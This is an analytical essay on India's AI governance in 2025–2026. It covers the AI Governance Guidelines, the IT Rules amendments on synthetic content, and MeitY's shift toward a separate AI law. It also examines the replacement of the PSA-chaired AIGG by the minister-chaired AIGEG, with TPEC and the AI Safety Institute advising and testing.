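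The best argument against the committee's position is that existing law misses some harms. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, the committee's annexure lists four statutes, on disability, transgender people, wages, and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. None is a general ban on discrimination by private employers, so an applicant whom the software rejects for being too old may have no claim under them. The committee also named loss of control over AI systems as one of six main categories of risk, but its table of harms and applicable laws has no entry for it. For that risk, it recommended human oversight and, where machines act too fast for people to oversee, automatic circuit breakers.

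MeitY and the drafters would reply that the table is only illustrative and that Parliament can fill each gap with an amendment. That is reasonable for recruitment, where a few clauses in employment law might be enough, but less convincing for loss of control, because the danger comes from the system itself and may not fall within any one sector. Under a framework that regulates only uses, nobody is clearly responsible for such a system before someone uses it.

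### New rules under old laws

In February 2026 the government did roughly what the Guidelines recommended when it amended the IT Rules, the regulations under the IT Act that bind online platforms. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) describes the main changes. The rules now define AI-generated and synthetic content, but exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms must remove such content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. The government has also proposed labels that stay visible as long as the content is on screen.

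These are binding rules with a short deadline, and they needed no new Act. The committee had suggested that the new coordinating group review the law on content authentication and then advise MeitY, but the ministry changed the rules two months before it set up the group.

Nadkarni reports that the Reserve Bank also gave banks and other regulated firms until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyberattacks that use frontier AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing model risks, including those of AI models that banks buy from others. The telecoms regulator, TRAI, followed with draft guidelines in October, and CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity response team, issued audit guidelines in November.

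The Reserve Bank's work is the best evidence for the committee's approach, because it shows a regulator with expertise and power over licensed firms acting within months. But the makers of general-purpose chatbots have no such supervisor, and the Reserve Bank's power over how banks use a model does not extend to how developers build it.

### The turn towards a law

MeitY kept to the committee's position at first. On 19 December 2025 it told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single law across sectors at that stage. Three months later Parliament's standing committee on IT, which had taken evidence from MeitY five times, mildly disagreed and recommended exploring "a comprehensive legislation to prevent misuse of AI" and possible age restrictions for some platforms. It also urged the government to speed up amendments to the IT Rules, although The Pioneer reported that MeitY had notified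 some of them in February. The standing committee last heard from the ministry in January, which may explain the discrepancy.

In April MeitY set up its coordinating body, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that unnamed senior officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models. The plan was at an early stage, but it would have been a real departure from the Guidelines because the rules would apply to companies that make or sell AI, regardless of what their customers do with it.

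Vaishnaw said on 11 June that he saw "a requirement for a new law", since Parliament had passed the IT Act in 2000, long before today's AI (exchange4media, *AI era may need a new rulebook*, 2026). On 3 July Krishnan, the IT Secretary, who had written the foreword to the Guidelines, told reporters that existing law had been adequate so far but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". Six days later, according to Nadkarni, he said that the ministry would consult stakeholders and begin drafting, but would not say when a law might appear.

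The official case against a separate law had thus lasted about seven months. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that when Vaishnaw returned to the subject in October, he did not say why the government had changed its mind. One plausible cause is the arrival of models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank said that models like Anthropic's Mythos were occupying the government's attention. Such models threaten many sectors at once, so they fit poorly into a system that divides AI by use.

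According to Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, the consultation paper Vaishnaw promised on 8 October was to cover safety, retraining workers, inclusion and limiting harm. In IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he also singled out deepfakes and said industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling AI's risks. He repeated that a law alone cannot regulate AI. The law he has in mind may therefore be lighter than the change of position suggests, and could still rely heavily on companies to regulate themselves.

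Two weeks later he said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for legislation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). But the consultation paper was now due only in the "coming weeks". The original 30-day deadline passed on 7 November. The Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that MeitY had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. That is a fair reason to revise the paper, but the models will keep changing, and MeitY may never publish it if it waits for them to stop.

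## Who was to be in charge, and who is?

The Guidelines suggested that the PSA chair India's coordinating body for AI. When MeitY set the body up on 13 April 2026, it made its own minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the chair and the PSA an ordinary member. It also changed the name from the AI Governance Group (AIGG) to the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG).

The table compares these two with the inter-ministerial committee that the draft had proposed.

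| | Draft's committee (January 2025) | AIGG (November 2025) | AIGEG (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Unclear; MeitY and the PSA were to set it up | PSA | Minister of Electronics and IT, with the junior minister as vice-chair |
| Members | MeitY, NITI Aayog, the Reserve Bank, the securities regulator SEBI and other regulators; experts from industry and universities | MeitY; home and external affairs ministries; science and telecoms departments; NITI Aayog; Office of the PSA; at least seven regulators and sectoral bodies | PSA; Chief Economic Adviser; head of NITI Aayog; secretaries for telecoms, economic affairs and science; National Security Council Secretariat; MeitY's Secretary as convener |
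| Mandate | Align the work of existing authorities, issue joint guidance, strengthen laws, promote self-regulation | Coordinate policy, hold firms to existing law, study risks and legal gaps, promote responsible AI | The AIGG's mandate, plus jobs and the pace of AI deployment |
| Support | Technical secretariat inside MeitY | TPEC and AISI | TPEC |

### The draft's committee and secretariat

Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, a legal summary of the draft, describes the committee as "led by" the PSA and MeitY. In the draft's own heading, which the Centre for Internet & Society reproduced in its comments, the subcommittee wrote only that MeitY and the PSA "should establish an empowered mechanism to coordinate AI Governance". The two would set up the committee together, but the heading does not specify who would chair its meetings, so "led by" is probably a loose paraphrase.

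The committee would have met regularly. According to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), its tasks would have included getting a clear view of AI systems from private companies that had no dealings with any regulator. This was sensible, since a system built on sectoral regulators can easily miss such companies. *An Advisory Group under IndiaAI Mission releases Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a summary by the exam-coaching company Vision IAS, is the source for including the Reserve Bank and SEBI on the proposed list.

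The technical secretariat would have done the daily work, such as mapping the industry, assessing risks and developing standards. USISPF's *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) quotes the plan to staff it with "existing MeitY officials as well as lateral hires, young professionals, and consultants". USISPF supported the plan because it thought the ministry lacked the capacity for the job. Neither the committee nor the secretariat would have had statutory powers at first, because the subcommittee wanted more analysis before recommending them.

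Outside groups preferred the committee to the secretariat. Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) called the committee a good approach "in principle" because it would help departments reach a common understanding. The Centre for Internet & Society doubted that coordination inside government would be enough to manage AI's risks. It also asked for safeguards to let officials in a secretariat housed by MeitY make their own decisions. RegHorizon's *Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests it should be checking, and of preferential treatment for AI projects run by the government or by large technology companies.

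### Who would do what under the Guidelines

MeitY's drafting committee dropped the technical secretariat and shared out the work as follows:

- The AIGG, under the PSA, would develop policy and coordinate it across ministries and regulators.
- The Office of the PSA would have a seat on the AIGG and also brief it, as one of several advisory bodies.
- MeitY, as the nodal ministry, would be responsible for the "overall adoption and regulation" of AI.
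- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), which MeitY would appoint, would advise the AIGG on strategy and on putting it into practice.
- The IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI), part of MeitY's IndiaAI Mission, would do research and testing and draft standards.
- Sectoral regulators would watch for harm, issue rules and enforce the law in their own fields.

This made the PSA the chair but left most of the resources with MeitY. To get expert advice or have an AI system tested, the PSA would have turned to bodies that the ministry had appointed or funded.

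The committee also gave MeitY and the AIGG overlapping jobs. MeitY would have overall responsibility for regulation, and the AIGG for "policy development and coordination". The Guidelines do not settle which would prevail if, for example, the AIGG wanted a strict rule on AI companions for children and MeitY thought the rule would hold back Indian start-ups.

Size was another problem. The committee wanted a "small and effective decision-making body", but its illustrative list of members named fourteen institutions besides the PSA.

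### What MeitY set up instead

The government publicly kept to this plan for some months. In January 2026 the Office of the PSA published a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, which developed the Guidelines' techno-legal approach. It kept the Guidelines' institutional scheme, with an AIGG under the PSA, TPEC to advise the AIGG, and AISI to test and evaluate systems. On 15 February the Press Information Bureau's backgrounder still listed the AIGG among the bodies to be established in the short term.

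Two months later MeitY issued a two-page office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, became vice-chair. MeitY has three of the ten seats, and the finance ministry has two, through the Chief Economic Adviser and the Secretary for Economic Affairs. With ten members, AIGEG is closer than the AIGG to the small group the drafting committee wanted. Nadkarni called AIGEG India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across government.

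The first six of AIGEG's nine terms of reference repeat the Guidelines' description of the AIGG almost word for word. The other three are new and concern the economy:

1. AIGEG should work with industry on a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, including which jobs it will affect, where, and whether it will replace workers or assist them.
2. It should sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to the available data and skills, the state of the law and how well workers could adjust.
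3. It should assess the effects on the labour market in advance and plan for them, taking account of informal work and differences between regions.

Under the second task, AIGEG could put a call-centre system under "defer" even if it worked well, because it would put thousands of people in one city out of work within a year. This caution differs from anything in the sutras, which concern harm from the system itself. The memorandum does not specify whether a company would have to obey the label.

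Unnamed officials told Aryan that AIGEG would also direct most of the funding to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, and look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months. The memorandum gives the group no budget, so any money would have to come through a ministry or the IndiaAI Mission.

Several institutions on the AIGG's suggested list are missing from AIGEG. The external affairs ministry has no seat, although AIGEG's tasks include overseeing India's "position" on AI governance. The home ministry is also absent, though the National Security Council Secretariat can represent some of its concerns. No regulator is a member. The defence ministry is missing too, as a commentary in ThePrint pointed out, but the drafting committee had not suggested it.

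### Why the chair changed

The government has explained why it created AIGEG but not why it passed over the PSA, whom the Guidelines had suggested as chair. Its press release, reprinted in The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, presents the group as carrying out recommendations from both the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual report on the economy. The Survey had called for an authority that could align AI deployment with "labour realities and social stability priorities". IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* adds that the group should make coordination faster. These reasons explain the economists and the new tasks.

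Any further explanation is inference. The reason may have been protocol, because it would be awkward for an adviser to chair a group that includes two ministers. MeitY may already have been thinking about a law, which a minister would have to take through Parliament. It may also have wanted control of a subject it regards as its own. Vaishnaw, as minister, approved the MeitY memorandum that made him chair.

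It is unclear whether AIGEG had met or decided anything by early December 2026. Overlapping roles make this hard to judge from outside. When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation in October, he could have been acting on the group's advice or only as head of his ministry.

### TPEC and the Safety Institute

MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) set up TPEC on the same day as AIGEG. The ministry's Secretary, S. Krishnan, chairs it. Its members include two academics: Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. Three industry bodies also send representatives: Nasscom for software, the Data Security Council of India, which Nasscom founded, and MAIT for hardware manufacturers.

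TPEC is a standing body with no power to make rules. It briefs AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation, developments abroad and India's AI diplomacy. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reports that AIGEG will set strategic direction and TPEC will provide expert advice for its decisions. MeitY took TPEC's terms from the Guidelines so directly that the order still refers to the "AI Governance Group".

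The membership is narrower than the Guidelines' drafting committee intended. The committee wanted experts in law, public administration and national security as well as engineering. Krishnan has experience of administration, but the list names no specialist in law or policing, though an industry body could send one. It also includes no consumer or civil-liberties group. The Centre for Internet & Society had asked for civil-society members in the secretariat proposed in the draft, and TPEC has inherited much of that secretariat's advisory role.

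Krishnan also convenes AIGEG, so he chairs the committee that gives advice and helps run the group that receives it. This may help the two bodies work together more smoothly, but AIGEG is less likely to hear advice that MeitY dislikes.

AISI already existed when the Guidelines came out. The drafting committee wanted it to evaluate AI systems for risk, draft standards and testing methods, train officials, and forecast AI's effects on areas such as privacy and labour. It would also give TPEC and the coordinating group risk assessments and reports on companies' compliance, and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee suggested a "hub-and-spoke" structure, in which a central office coordinates work at other institutions, and a dedicated secretariat for research, drafting and training.

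That is a long list for an institute without regulatory powers. It can test a model if the developer cooperates, but the Guidelines don't oblige developers to do so. The committee asked the government to give AISI "adequate resources" but didn't name a sum. The Mission was also funding projects on technical problems such as removing bias and making a trained model forget particular data, and the committee wanted this work to continue. It is unclear how many systems AISI has tested, and with what results.

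### A bad credit decision at a bank

Suppose a bank buys an AI model to score applications for small-business loans. The model treats irregular phone payments as a sign of risk, so it rejects many women who share a phone with their husbands. One of them, a tailor who has always repaid her loans on time, complains. The work would be divided like this:

1. The bank would hear her complaint first, through the channel that the Guidelines advise.
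2. The Reserve Bank would enforce the rules. The Guidelines make it responsible for AI in finance, together with the finance ministry, and it already supervises the bank.
3. AISI could test the model for bias, or give the Reserve Bank a method for doing so. The Centre for Internet & Society had warned that a credit model and a medical one need different tests, so AISI would need the regulator's help to decide what to measure.
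4. TPEC would advise on any wider problem. The developer might, for example, have sold the same model to insurers and employers.
5. AIGEG would set the policy. It could issue guidelines for all the sectors concerned, recommend a change in the law, or move AI credit scoring from "deploy" to "pilot".
6. MeitY would prepare any amendment to the Information Technology Act or its rules.

Only the first two steps could get the tailor her loan. The others might protect later applicants, and the change from AIGG to AIGEG makes a practical difference to those steps. The drafting committee would have given the Reserve Bank a seat on the AIGG. On AIGEG, the Secretary for Economic Affairs can represent the finance ministry, but the Reserve Bank officials who inspect banks and know how lending models fail would need an invitation. So would the telecoms and medical research bodies, which have expertise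 in their own fields and would also have had seats on the AIGG.

### A minister or a scientific adviser?

The PSA can recommend a bill, but Vaishnaw, as a minister, can take one to the cabinet and defend it in Parliament, where members can also question him about AIGEG's failures. His other portfolios include information and broadcasting, which is useful for dealing with deepfakes in the news. Prasada is also a junior minister for commerce and industry, the ministry whose officials are handling AI and copyright.

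But this authority is limited, because other cabinet ministers are Vaishnaw's equals and AIGEG's terms of reference give him no power to overrule them. The commentary in ThePrint made the same point: "coordination is not the same as command". Vaishnaw also runs the railways and may not have much time for a group that needs regular attention.

The PSA's main advantage is distance from the ministry that promotes AI. MeitY's IndiaAI Mission funds Indian models, so the ministry has a stake in their success. If AISI found that a model built with the Mission's money gave dangerous medical advice in Tamil, the finding would start inside the Mission, go to a committee under MeitY's Secretary and end with a group under MeitY's minister. All three would have a reason to play it down. As chair, the PSA would have less to lose by publishing it. Mohanty and Sahu reported that the government had already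 asked the PSA's office to consult ministries on AI regulation.

The Guidelines would not have made the PSA very independent, though. AISI and TPEC would still have belonged to MeitY, and the PSA serves the same government as the minister. If the government is preparing a law, there is a good case for having a minister in charge. The loss of the regulators' seats is probably more serious than the change of chair, because regulators will have to enforce much of what AIGEG decides. MeitY could restore the seats with a one-page amendment to its memorandum and keep Vaishnaw as chair.
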